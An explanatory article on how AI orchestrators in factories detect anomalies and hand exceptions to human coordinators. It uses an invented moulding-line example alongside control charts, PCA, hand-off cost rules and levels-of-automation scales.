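# AI Process Managers and Human Coordinators in Manufacturing

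## What a limited-autonomy orchestrator is

A limited-autonomy orchestrator is AI software that monitors a production process, coordinates the machines and other programs involved, and decides which deviations to handle itself and which to pass to a human coordinator. The plant lets it take only listed actions on its own, each within a set range. The coordinator decides what to do about the remaining cases. Factories automated the control of individual machines long ago, but operators and shift supervisors have usually worked out what has gone wrong and chosen a remedy. The orchestrator takes over part of that work.

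"Limited-autonomy orchestrator" is a descriptive label, not a standard term. Researchers and vendors describe similar software as "industrial agents" or "agentic AI". Programmers also use "orchestration" more narrowly. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), for example, uses it for the software layer that passes messages between AI agents and records what they share.

### One deviation on a moulding line

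This example uses an invented injection-moulding line that makes one plastic housing every 10 seconds. The machine melts plastic granules, injects the melt into a mould, holds it under pressure while it cools, and ejects the part. An orchestrator watches the line alongside one coordinator per shift, who can't inspect all 2,880 housings made in eight hours. The events and limits below are also invented, but the physics follows two studies. Yan, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Actionable World Models for Industrial Process Control*, recorded the pressure inside real moulds, two of them running 10-second cycles. Ayad (2026), in *MouldIt*, started from one recorded cycle of a real part and generated thousands of synthetic good and faulty ones.

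A sensor in the mould records the pressure through every cycle. The curve climbs as plastic fills the cavity, peaks, stays high during the holding phase and falls as the part cools. The orchestrator compares each curve with a reference from a stable run. It has permission to change the mould temperature by up to 2 °C and the holding pressure by up to 3% from its reference setting, and to divert suspect housings into a quarantine bin.

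Early in the shift, the mould runs slightly cold and the curves move away from the reference. The orchestrator raises the temperature by one degree and the curves return to the reference. The software logs the change without notifying the coordinator.

An hour later the pressure peak jumps to 9% above the reference and stays there for six cycles, or one minute of production. This is an anomaly, a measurement or pattern that departs from the process's normal behaviour. Many anomalies are harmless. Ayad treats a change of up to 2% in signal strength as ordinary variation and a rise of 8 to 20% during filling and holding as a fault, but warns that the sizes of the synthetic defects are modelling choices. A rise that large suggests overpacking, in which the machine forces too much plastic into the mould. Overpacking can cause flash, surplus plastic that distorts the part.

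The obvious remedy is to lower the holding pressure by about 9%. The orchestrator may change it by no more than 3%, so the anomaly becomes an exception, which is an anomaly that the orchestrator may not or cannot settle and therefore hands to the coordinator. The software diverts the housings to the bin and starts the hand-off. A hand-off transfers both the information about the case (here the curves, the time of the jump, the number of quarantined parts and the suspected cause) and the authority to decide. From then on, the coordinator decides whether to change the holding pressure.

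The coordinator checks a few housings from the bin and finds no flash and normal weights. If the parts are good, the reading is probably wrong, so the coordinator stops the machine, finds residue on the pressure sensor, cleans it, restarts the line and releases the parts.

Yan and colleagues use the same case to explain why they rule out fully automatic control in this setting. Their model estimates which machine settings would explain a changed curve. If the peak is high, its output may be a lower pressure setting when the correct action is to clean the sensor. On the invented line, a 9% cut would have pushed good housings towards the range that Ayad labels underpacking, which can leave a mould incompletely filled. More training data of the same kind would not obviously help, because a pressure curve alone cannot separate two causes that produce the same curve. The coordinator settled the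 question by inspecting the parts, which gave her information the software did not have.

The frequency of these calls depends heavily on the detector. Ayad reports a false alarm rate (the share of normal cases that a detector wrongly flags) of about 5% and calls that high for production. On the moulding line, which makes 2,880 housings a shift, a 5% rate would produce 144 false alarms a shift, or one every 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A coordinator who had to investigate each one would have little time for other work.

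### Where the orchestrator sits in a plant

The bottom layer of a plant's equipment consists of sensors, which measure the process, and actuators, such as valves and motors, which act on it. A controller compares a sensor's measurement with a target, called a set point, and sends a command to the actuator. The US standards institute NIST describes this arrangement as a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Many factories run these loops on small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers. On the moulding line, a controller automatically keeps the mould at its set temperature. The orchestrator made its one-degree correction by changing the set point, and the controller then heated the mould to match.

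Operators see the process through a supervisory display, where they can read measurements and change set points. Above it, production software called a manufacturing execution system tracks orders and work in progress, and a business planning system handles purchasing and logistics. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* summary, which describes a widely used standard for connecting factory and business systems, gives automatic control a response time of under a second. Supervisory and production software works on a scale of seconds to days, and business planning on a scale of days to months.

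The orchestrator has no level of its own in that scheme. It reads from the controllers and the production software, and sends set points or work instructions back down. Its usefulness depends on how much it can read. The trade publisher TechTarget gives the example of an agent that checks spare-parts stock before recommending a repair, and adds that such connections make an agent better informed without putting it in charge of the plant. With access to the maintenance records, the orchestrator on the moulding line might have found that nobody had cleaned the pressure sensor for weeks, and listed a dirty sensor among the suspected causes.

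Safety equipment is separate from the orchestrator. A safety instrumented system uses its own sensors, logic and actuators to bring a plant to a safe state automatically when a measurement crosses a preset limit. NIST notes that plants often keep it independent so that a failure of ordinary process control does not disable it, although some newer designs let the two exchange data. Such systems are typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. A moulding machine usually has simpler safeguards, such as an interlock that keeps the mould from closing while a guard is open.

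Designers of AI agents generally leave this layer in place. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant with 11 independent safety functions, none of which the agents were allowed to bypass. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise keeps every command to physical equipment subject to the existing control logic and interlocks. This protects people and machinery from many bad commands but does little for product quality, because a housing that is 5% underfilled does not trip a safety system.

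### Advising, acting within limits, acting throughout

Plants can give the same software very different powers. In what engineers call decision support, the software diagnoses a fault or recommends an action and leaves the action to a person. On the moulding line, it would recommend lowering the holding pressure and wait. Under limited autonomy, it corrects the mould temperature itself and refers the 9% peak to the coordinator. Under full autonomy, it would also have cut the pressure, and the coordinator would have learned of the change from the log or from defective parts.

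The difference lies mostly in which actions the agent can take without approval, which is one of the questions on TechTarget's checklist for buyers. Permission can vary by action. A plant might let the software quarantine parts freely, correct temperatures within two degrees, and only advise on pressure. In TechTarget's assessment, industrial agents now mostly coordinate, route and recommend, and few control physical equipment.

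A similar three-way division appears in Vision Systems Design's *Balancing Autonomy and Human Oversight in Manufacturing AI*, a podcast interview with Dijam Panigrahi, co-founder of the industrial software company GridRaster. Panigrahi's tiers are "human-in-the-loop", "limited autonomy" and "full autonomy", and the choice between them depends on how serious a mistake would be. Software might inspect aircraft seats for tears alone, because a missed tear annoys a passenger. A person needs to check for missing rivets even if the software finds nearly all of them. But in Panigrahi's human-in-the-loop tier, AI could do 80% of the work while people keep certain key decisions, which is close to what limited autonomy means here. Ren and colleagues instead use five capability levels, the second of which covers agents that complete well-defined tasks alone and need a person when something unexpected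 happens. Formal scales of automation make finer distinctions.

"Human in the loop" is an especially unreliable guide. NIST applies it to systems that only monitor, sending sensor values to a person with no connection between the sensors and the actuators. *Humanwashing* (2026) revisits a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues in which a person is part of the control loop itself, and argues that describing a human as in or on "the loop" tells a reader little about who controls or oversees what. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) argues that in several systems with the label, the person is in control and the AI assists, which is the reverse of what the label suggests.

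*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a related term, "human on the loop", more precisely, as an arrangement in which the system makes decisions by default and a person can prevent, change or override them. This fits the coordinator's role in the temperature correction, provided the coordinator can see and reverse it. It does not fit the pressure peak, where the holding pressure stays unchanged until the coordinator decides. One person can hold both roles within an hour, so describing the whole line as "human in the loop" leaves out most of what a buyer or an inspector needs to know.

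### Jidoka, and what an orchestrator adds to it

Machines that signal for help are much older than AI. Toyota's production system rests partly on jidoka, which the company translates loosely as "automation with a human touch". Toyota traces the idea to the looms of Sakichi Toyoda, including an 1896 loom that stopped when the weft thread broke. In a modern plant, a machine that detects an abnormality stops and lights the andon, a display board that shows workers where the problem is. Workers can raise the same signal with a cord or call button, and Toyota says work does not resume until someone has resolved the problem. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* adds that the practice frees operators from continuously watching machines, so they can do tasks that need skill and judgement. This account relies on Toyota's own descriptions of its method, which do not measure its effects.

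Jidoka already includes the anomaly, the exception and the hand-off. The loom only has to judge whether the thread is whole and stop if it isn't. Stopping a loom costs little money and is rarely dangerous, and everyone nearby can see that it has stopped. A person then finds the cause and fixes it.

An orchestrator also interprets the fault and picks a response, often while the line keeps running. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that ordinary process control and safety systems do not necessarily determine what to do after a fault. Operators normally read the alarms, identify the likely cause, weigh the available interventions and act before the plant shuts itself down. The researchers give these steps to agents built on large language models, which are AI systems trained mainly on text. The agents can respond by starting a standby pump or reducing throughput, but the researchers note that an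 agent may identify the fault correctly and still recommend an action that brings the shutdown on sooner.

Errors of this kind are harder to see than a stopped loom. If the residue on the moulding line's sensor had raised the reading by 2.5% instead of 9%, the remedy would have been within the orchestrator's 3% limit. The software would then have lowered the pressure on a healthy process and logged a successful correction. Limits cap the size of such a mistake but do not prevent it.

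Some rules for calling a person would also miss a dirty sensor. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, the software proposes an action, simulates it and checks the result, and repeats this until it finds a valid action or runs out of attempts. It hands control to a cautious fallback program or a human operator only after the last attempt fails, so the operator would not be called when the software accepts a wrong action. A dirty sensor could cause this mistake, because the lower pressure would pass the check at the first attempt if the simulation used the sensor's reading as true.

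Toyota says that jidoka also requires workers to do a job thoroughly by hand and learn what an abnormality looks like before anyone builds the detection into a machine. An orchestrator's model of normal operation can come from recorded data, so a plant could install one without workers first gaining that experience, or keep it running long after the experienced workers have left.

### The evidence, and what each kind can answer

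No single method covers the whole path from the sensor to the coordinator's decision. A simulation can test thousands of dirty sensors overnight, but it usually doesn't include a coordinator. Accident reports describe real people under pressure, though each covers only one case. The table lists the main kinds of evidence and the question about the moulding line that each would be used to answer.

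| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Engineering theory | Which decisions should the orchestrator take, which should the coordinator keep, and what tends to go wrong with each division? |
| Standards and law | What must the plant's owner and the software's supplier provide, and who must be able to intervene? |
| Software tests without people | Does the software detect the raised peak, how often does it raise a false alarm, and does its chosen response work? |
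| Experiments with operators | Does a coordinator decide faster or better with the software's diagnosis on the screen, and notice when that diagnosis is wrong? |
| Long-term studies | Can a coordinator who has left diagnosis to software for years still do it unaided? |
| Reports from working plants | What do companies actually let such software do, and how do the people beside it describe the work? |
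| Accident investigations | When automation and people failed together and caused harm, at which point did the hand-off break down? |

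## How anomalies are detected and routed to a person

An orchestrator collects sensor measurements, models how they normally behave, and scores each new case by its distance from that model. It flags cases that score above a threshold. For each flag, it looks for the variables responsible, suggests a cause, and then either acts or hands the case to the coordinator.

### Collecting measurements and learning what is normal

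In the simulated chemical plant that Vyas and Mercangöz built, the anomaly detector receives 34 process measurements, such as temperatures and pressures, and eight commands from controllers to their actuators every half-minute. The commands matter because a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cooler loses efficiency, the controller opens the cooling valve further to keep the temperature on target. For a while, the valve command may be the only number that looks unusual.

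Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025) point out in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems* that plants rarely have labelled examples of every possible fault. Many detectors therefore learn only from normal operation and flag whatever departs from it. Vyas and Mercangöz trained their detector on 3,040 samples, about 25 hours of simulated operation, including periods at 70% and 85% of normal throughput and disturbances such as warmer cooling water. Without the periods of reduced throughput, the detector could have mistaken a planned slowdown for a fault.

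A manufacturing process can run normally and still make bad products. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a chapter of its statistics handbook, separates control limits, which show whether a process is behaving consistently, from specification limits, which show whether the product will work. If a moulding line consistently makes underweight housings, a detector trained on that line would not flag them.

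### Control charts

The simplest detector follows one measurement over time. In the 1920s the statistician Walter Shewhart proposed a chart with a centre line at the process mean and limits a fixed distance above and below it. Industry has settled on a distance of three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely the readings normally spread.

If the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 0.27% of the points from a healthy process fall outside those limits by chance. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a textbook chapter on statistical process control, calculates that false alarms are therefore 1/0.0027, or about 370, points apart on average. A chart of peak pressure on the moulding line gains a point every 10 seconds, so it would raise about 23 false alarms a day.

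The same arithmetic gives the average delay before a real fault triggers an alarm. If each point after the fault has a probability p of crossing a limit, the average wait is 1/p points. A jump of three standard deviations takes about two cycles to detect. A shift of one standard deviation takes about 44 cycles, or more than seven minutes of production. Moving the limits in to two standard deviations cuts that wait to about six cycles, but then a process with no fault sets off the alarm every 22 cycles, or more than once every four minutes. The trade magazine Quality Digest describes the same trade-off and concludes that neither choice is inherently better.

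Some anomalies are visible only across many points. Thirty pressure peaks in a row might all be slightly high but within the limits. Engineers catch these patterns with extra rules, such as an alarm after eight consecutive points on one side of the centre line. According to NIST, adding the full set, known as the Western Electric rules, shortens the average gap between false alarms from 371 points to about 92. On the moulding line, that would mean 94 false alarms a day instead of 23.

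These rates also depend on assumptions that factory data often break. When data are skewed, more points from a healthy process cross one of the limits. In an example from NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a count that averages 0.8 has a 0.9% chance of a false alarm at the upper limit instead of the intended 0.1%. Consecutive mouldings share the same mould temperature and batch of plastic, so their readings are not independent and false alarms tend to cluster. The mean and standard deviation are also estimates. Shewhart's rule of thumb was to collect at least 25 samples of four readings before calling a process stable.

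### Monitoring many measurements together

If a plant draws a separate chart for each measurement, false alarms become more frequent as the number of charts grows. With 42 independent charts, each with a 0.27% false alarm rate, about 11% of samples would trigger at least one false alarm. Separate charts also miss faults that show only in the relationship between measurements.

Principal component analysis (PCA) deals with both problems. It finds the main patterns in which measurements rise and fall together during normal operation, and describes each new case by how strongly it follows each pattern. Engineers usually keep the patterns that explain most of the variation and treat the rest as noise. They then calculate two numbers for each new case:

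- T² = Σ tᵢ²/λᵢ, where tᵢ is the case's score on pattern i and λᵢ is the variance of that score in normal operation. T² is large when a case follows the usual patterns to an unusual extent.
- SPE = ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the set of measurements, x̂ is the best reconstruction of it from the retained patterns, and SPE stands for squared prediction error. SPE is large when the measurements no longer fit together in the usual way.

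Suppose the moulding line also had a scale that weighed every housing. Peak pressure and weight normally rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. The engineer rescales each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then runs PCA. This gives a strong pattern, in which both move together (variance 1.9), and a weak one, in which they move in opposite directions (variance 0.1). The engineer keeps only the strong pattern. If the data are normally distributed, 1% of healthy cases would exceed a T² limit of about 6.6, and 1% would exceed an SPE limit of about 0.66.

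If a housing is overpacked, its pressure and weight might both be 2.8 standard deviations high. Neither would cross a three-standard-deviation limit on its own chart, but T² is 8.3, above its limit. SPE is zero because the two measurements still agree. If residue on the sensor instead raises the pressure reading by 2.8 standard deviations while the weight stays at its mean, T² is only 2.1, but SPE is 3.9, six times its limit. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends using the two charts together because T² covers variation that the model describes, while SPE covers new variation outside the model.

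The scale would help most when a sensor error is small enough that the orchestrator could otherwise respond to the faulty reading by adjusting the pressure within its 3% limit, without calling anyone.

Running two charts gives each healthy case two chances to trigger a false alarm, so each chart needs a stricter limit. *Real-time Monitoring of Functional Data* (2022) and *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025), which apply T² and SPE to whole curves like those from the mould, correct for this in slightly different ways. For an overall false alarm rate of 1%, both corrections set each chart's rate at about 0.5%.

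Theoretical limits can also be very inaccurate. Vyas and Mercangöz kept 23 patterns, which explained 95.6% of the variation in their training data. The theoretical T² limit for a 1% false alarm rate was 42.1, but 1% of their normal samples exceeded 67.9, so they used the higher figure. Their detector responds only after a statistic has exceeded its limit for three samples in a row. This filters out brief spikes but delays the response by at least a minute. It also filters less than it would if samples were independent, because one odd sample makes the next more likely.

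### Neural networks and images

PCA can only represent relationships that are roughly straight lines. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, can also learn curved ones. Engineers train it on normal cases, so it should reconstruct those well and unusual cases badly. The anomaly score is often the same ‖x − x̂‖² as before, with the network's output as x̂. But a very flexible network may also reconstruct a faulty case accurately, so the fault gets a low score.

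Software scores each location in a photograph because a scratch might cover 50 pixels in an image of a million, too few to change the average error noticeably. The scores form an anomaly map, an image in which brighter areas look less like the good parts in the training set. One method subtracts a reconstruction of the photograph from the original. Another describes each small patch numerically and scores it by its distance from the closest match among patches from good parts. The highest value on the map often becomes the score for the whole housing.

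The map shows a coordinator where to look but doesn't identify the mark. A film of oil or a new reflection can appear as bright on the map as a scratch.

Language-model agents can now build such detectors. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents study the data, draft several detection methods, choose one using a trained scoring model, write the code and report the results. It handles sensor series, tables, networks and images. This could save a plant a lot of engineering work, but someone still has to measure how many false alarms the detector raises on the plant's own products.

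### Setting the threshold when defects are rare

The moulding line runs around the clock and makes 8,640 housings a day. Suppose 0.1% of them, or between eight and nine a day, are defective. A detector that catches 95% of defects and wrongly flags 1% of good parts would flag about 8 defective housings and 86 good ones each day, because good parts far outnumber defective ones. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly anomalous, would be about 9%. At five minutes each, checking all the flagged housings would take almost eight hours a day.

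A stricter threshold might catch only 80% of the defects but wrongly flag 0.1% of the good parts.

| Result per day | 95% detected, 1% false alarms | 80% detected, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Defective housings flagged | about 8 | about 7 |
| Good housings flagged | about 86 | about 9 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 44% |
| Time spent checking | 7.9 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Defective housings missed | 0.4 | 1.7 |

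The first setting catches 1.3 more defects a day but takes 6.6 more hours of checking, or about five hours for each extra defect. The extra checking isn't worthwhile if a missed defect means replacing a cheap housing, but it probably is if the housing protects someone from an electric shock.

A detector can have a high headline accuracy score and still have this problem. One common score, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly ranks above a randomly chosen normal case. On one network data set, Yu and colleagues report 0.93 out of 1 on this measure, but only 0.01 on a related summary of precision. Such a gap is possible when anomalies are very rare.

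*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes similar odds in computer security, where analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and a negligible fraction turn out to be real intrusions. First-tier staff close most of the alerts and pass the rest to specialists.

A factory can reduce the load on coordinators without missing more defects. The orchestrator can combine related flags, so that six high pressure peaks in a row become one exception. It can also run a second automatic test, such as weighing the flagged housing, before it calls anyone. The second test helps only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. For example, two cameras that share a lamp will both misread the same reflection.

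### From a flag to a suspected cause

To find out why a case was flagged as an anomaly, software usually starts by splitting the anomaly score into each variable's contribution. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes the standard method, which treats the variable with the largest contribution as the most likely to be faulty.

This can fail when there are few related measurements. In the example of the dirty sensor and the scale, the reconstruction puts both pressure and weight at 1.4. The pressure reading is 1.4 above that value and the weight reading 1.4 below it, so each contributes half of the error. The software can detect that the two disagree but can't identify which is wrong. With a second pressure sensor in the mould, equally correlated with the others, the dirty sensor's share of the error would rise to two-thirds.

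Language models are used after this step. In Vyas and Mercangöz's framework, a diagnosis agent receives the variables with the largest contributions, the active alarms, recent trends, the state of the pumps, and any controllers that have reached the limit of their range. It ranks possible faults from a fixed catalogue, gives the evidence for and against each, and suggests checks an operator could make to tell them apart. Another agent then searches a database of the plant's equipment for possible remedies, such as a standby pump to replace one that has stopped.

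Conventional software can do some of this by matching symptoms to a table of known faults. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) compared a simple table of rules with a language model that works through problems at length before answering, using a widely used chemical plant simulator. In 15 runs where basic control would have let the plant shut down, the model named the correct cause every time, while the table, given the same information, named it in two. Both kept the plant running in all 15.

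The language model's advantage was therefore in explaining the fault. That matters to a coordinator, who has to send someone to repair the right equipment. The scoring was generous, though, because it counted a run as correct if the model named the cause at any point, even after a wrong first diagnosis.

### Deciding whether to act or call a person

Designers of these systems route cases in quite different ways. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an agent that handles alarms at a warehouse loading dock. It follows a written procedure, a tree with 44 decision points and 19 possible actions. The agent can take minor actions, such as redirecting packages, with little checking. Before it shuts down a robot with a faulty suction cup, it must confirm either that the remaining robots can handle the load or that leaving the faulty one on would make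 matters worse.

*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to correct a problem before alerting anyone. The system is for machines that process long sheets of material such as printed film. When performance drifts more than two standard deviations from its baseline, an agent retunes the controller. If performance recovers, the software keeps the new settings and logs a probable cause. If it doesn't, the software alerts the maintenance team. The log is important because retuning risks compensating for a worn bearing and delaying its repair. The trials simulated the retuning but did not test the alerts.

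Panigrahi's *The Real Bottleneck in Agentic AI Is Not the Model*, published in Manufacturing Business Technology, argues that software should call a person when a situation is unusual, as well as when a mistake would be serious. The software proceeds with familiar, low-risk actions, pauses for a quick confirmation on moderate-risk ones, and waits for a full review of anything high-risk or unusual. Panigrahi argues that operations staff should set these boundaries because they know what a needless call or a missed fault costs on their line. The article is a software executive's opinion and includes no trial data.

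Let q be the probability that the software's decision is wrong, h the probability that the coordinator's would be wrong, and C the cost of an error. Let r be the cost of the review, including the coordinator's time and any production lost while the line waits. If the software acts alone, the expected cost is qC. If it hands the case over, the expected cost is hC + r. Handing over is cheaper when

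(q − h)C > r.

Suppose the software errs in 5% of such cases and the coordinator in 2%, and a review costs €200. If an error costs €10,000, a review saves an average of 0.03 × €10,000 = €300, so the software should call the coordinator. If an error costs €5,000, a review saves an average of only €150, so the software should decide alone. The two options break even when an error costs about €6,670.

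The rule also gives a confidence threshold for each type of decision. With the same coordinator and review cost, the software should refer a decision to the coordinator when the chance of the €10,000 mistake exceeds 4%, or when the chance of the €5,000 mistake exceeds 6%. A single company-wide threshold of 95% confidence would be too lax for the first and too strict for the second.

The rule favours calling a person only when that person is more likely to be right. If h is at least q, a review adds cost without reducing errors. Both h and r can also change with workload. A coordinator with eight hours of flags to check will take longer to reach each one and may look less carefully, so unnecessary calls can make later, necessary ones less useful.

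The basic idea comes from pattern recognition research. The computer scientist C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analyses a classifier that may decline to answer. Its best policy is to reject a case when the probability of error exceeds the penalty for rejection divided by the penalty for an error. This is the hand-off rule with h set to zero, since Chow gave every rejection the same penalty and did not model the person who would take over the case.

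Later work on "learning to defer" took into account how accurate the person receiving the difficult cases is. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel trained a model to do this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed the mathematics for training the classifier together with the rule for when to defer. The software can then concentrate on cases that people find hard and leave people the ones they handle well.

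Training a system to choose whether it or a person should handle an anomaly requires records of human decisions, ideally with the right answer alongside. A factory has plenty of these records for common defects but very few for rare faults, where the choice of who decides often matters most. The records also describe particular people, and a new coordinator on the night shift may decide differently.

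### When the software misjudges its own chance of error

The hand-off rule works only if q is accurate. A system is calibrated if it is wrong in about 5% of the cases to which it assigns a 5% chance of error. Suppose it reports a 3% chance of error but is wrong 8% of the time. In the €10,000 example, human review then appears to save only €100, so the rule lets the software act. The true saving is €600, so each of these decisions costs on average €400 more than a hand-off would have.

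A language model's stated confidence may not be based on how often it has been right. The agents Li and colleagues describe assign confidence to each hypothesis based on the strength of the evidence. This may rank the hypotheses sensibly without showing how often a "90%" hypothesis is right. Panigrahi suggests checking whether the cases a system marks as uncertain are the ones that later need correction.

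That check misses the cases the software settles confidently on its own, because nobody reviews them. A plant has to audit a random sample of those cases as well. In the example above, 100 audited decisions would reveal about eight errors instead of the expected three.

Unfamiliar faults are harder to handle because an error rate measured on past cases does not apply to a fault that was absent from them. If nobody has recorded a dirty sensor, the software may misdiagnose every one as overpacking with high confidence. A fixed list of faults can make this worse. Vyas and Mercangöz's diagnosis agent must choose among named faults, and Alhazmi's model has a list of twelve diagnoses. If the probabilities across the list must add up to 100%, one diagnosis can look convincing simply because the others fit even worse.

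One safeguard is to bypass the cost rule when a case looks new. For example, a high SPE could trigger a hand-off to a person, whatever the value of q. This works for the dirty sensor only if the line also weighs its housings. Fixed limits, such as the 3% cap on pressure changes, still help when SPE gives no warning, because they do not depend on the software's confidence.

Processes also drift as moulds wear, suppliers change their plastic and summer air becomes more humid, so a model of normal behaviour gradually goes out of date. It may then raise many false alarms or, if the process has become more stable, have limits too wide to catch small faults. Some changes are abrupt but planned, such as a switch to another product. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) adapts PCA for such changes, so that the model can learn a new mode of operation without forgetting earlier ones.

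Retraining too often is also risky. If the software recalculates its limits every week from the previous week's data, it can start to treat the slow buildup of residue on a sensor as normal. NIST advises changing control limits only for a good reason, such as a major change to the process, a known event like a power cut, or at least 30 new data points from a process with no known changes. This suggests that someone should approve each new baseline for an orchestrator and keep the old one for comparison.

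### What an exception message contains

When the software calls the coordinator, they need enough information to take over. The table shows what a useful message might contain for the 9% pressure peak. The details, including a quarantine bin that holds 60 housings, are invented.

| Item | Moulding-line example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Peak pressure has been 9% above reference for six cycles. Mould temperature is normal. There are no weight readings. |
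| Suspected cause | Overpacking. A dirty pressure sensor would produce the same curve, and the last recorded cleaning was three weeks ago. |
| Confidence | Moderate. The available data cannot separate the two causes. |
| Time left | About nine minutes until the quarantine bin is full. |
| Options | Weigh three housings to tell the causes apart. Then lower the holding pressure or clean the sensor. |
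| Already done | Diverted six housings. Left the holding pressure unchanged because the correction exceeds the 3% limit. |

The evidence should include facts that count against the leading explanation. If the message contained only "overpacking, lower the pressure", a busy coordinator might lower the pressure without checking. Naming a dirty sensor as another possible cause, with a quick test for it, shows the coordinator what to inspect to determine which explanation is right.

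Systems often estimate the time left before a reading reaches its limit with a simple projection. Vyas and Mercangöz divide the distance to the limit by the current rate of change. If a temperature is 4 °C below its limit and rising by 0.5 °C a minute, the estimate is eight minutes. They warn that this is a short-term indicator and not a validated prediction. Alhazmi adds the precaution of reporting a trend as stable when its slope is smaller than its margin of statistical error, so that random noise does not produce a countdown.

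The coordinator needs a record of past actions because the software may have changed the process before alerting them. A coordinator who does not know that the software has already warmed the mould by a degree could misread the next few cycles. Alhazmi's software lists its recent actions and notes whether each had the predicted effect. It also projects what will happen if nobody changes anything, which a coordinator needs to judge whether waiting is safe. In a plant, the message should also state what the software will do if nobody answers in time.

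Alhazmi's experiments show how much the contents of a summary can matter, although a language model, rather than a person, read them. The model's summary of the plant gave the distance to every safety limit but listed production targets only as raw numbers beside the measurements. When the target for the product mix changed in one scenario, the model did nothing in any of the three runs, and the mix ended up 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added a line giving the gap between target and result, the model corrected the mix to within 0.2 points in all three runs.

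## Models for dividing authority between software and people

The hand-off rule compares the cost of reviewing a single decision with the cost of getting it wrong. Before a line starts up, the plant must also decide which actions the orchestrator may take, who approves the others and what happens if nobody answers a call. Engineers have proposed several models for dividing authority this way. The older ones come mostly from other fields, such as undersea vehicles and air traffic control.

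### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale dates from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table applies the scale to the 9% pressure peak on the moulding line, using the later wording from the US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998).

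| Level | What the software does about the pressure peak |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help. The coordinator finds the options and decides. |
| 2 | Lists every possible response. |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few, such as lowering the pressure or cleaning the sensor. |
| 4 | Suggests one response. |
| 5 | Suggests one and carries it out if the coordinator approves. |
| 6 | Announces a response and carries it out unless the coordinator vetoes it within a set time. |
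| 7 | Carries out a response, then always informs the coordinator. |
| 8 | Carries out a response and informs the coordinator only if asked. |
| 9 | Carries out a response and decides for itself whether to inform the coordinator. |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the coordinator. |

The council describes the levels as qualitative and relative, so level 8 does not mean twice as much automation as level 4. The orchestrator's level also varies by decision, so an average would be misleading. When it warmed the mould by a degree, it sent no notice but left a log entry that the coordinator could look up, which is roughly level 8. For the pressure peak, it offered a short list of responses, which is level 3.

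### Four functions instead of one level

The National Research Council judged that the ten levels applied best to choosing an action, and it added separate scales for gathering information and carrying out the action. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model with four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

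| Function | Temperature correction | Pressure peak |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors record every cycle. | Sensors record every cycle, and the coordinator inspects and weighs a few housings. |
| Analysing it | The orchestrator compares the curves with the reference. | The orchestrator names two possible causes, and the coordinator works out which is right. |
| Choosing an action | The orchestrator chooses, within 2 °C. | The coordinator chooses. |
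| Carrying it out | The orchestrator changes the set point and the controller heats the mould. | The coordinator cleans the sensor and restarts the line. |

Describing a plant by a single level of automation hides differences that matter when something goes wrong. Two plants might both call their software "semi-autonomous". At plant A, the software reads the sensors and diagnoses the fault, and a person chooses and applies the remedy. At plant B, a person inspects the parts and diagnoses the fault, and the software works out and applies new settings. A dirty sensor is more dangerous at plant A, where the person may see only a false reading and a diagnosis based on it, so that plant needs an independent measurement. At plant B, the person has already looked at the parts but may not notice that the software has applied the wrong setting, so the commands it sends need to be checked.

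Automating information also affects how much real choice a person has. One form the council lists is filtering, in which software highlights the items it rates as relevant or hides the rest. If the orchestrator left the sensor's last cleaning date off the screen, the coordinator would keep full authority over the holding pressure but would be more likely to make a bad decision about it. Other forms help the person, such as comparing several sensors to check that each is reliable.

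### Levels defined by the person's role

Researchers have recently drawn up new scales for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) groups these scales by whether they measure the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. The labels can be confusing because "consultant" on one agent-role scale means an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, while on a user-role scale the person is the consultant and the agent takes the lead.

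The user-based scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to work without its user. Applied to the moulding line, their five roles would look like this:

- **Operator:** the coordinator runs the diagnosis and asks the software for help, for example to compare two curves.
- **Collaborator:** the coordinator and the software divide the tasks, and the coordinator can take over the software's share at any time.
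- **Consultant:** the software leads and asks for advice, such as how much flash a customer will accept. The coordinator may have no direct way to take control.
- **Approver:** the software works alone until it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off.
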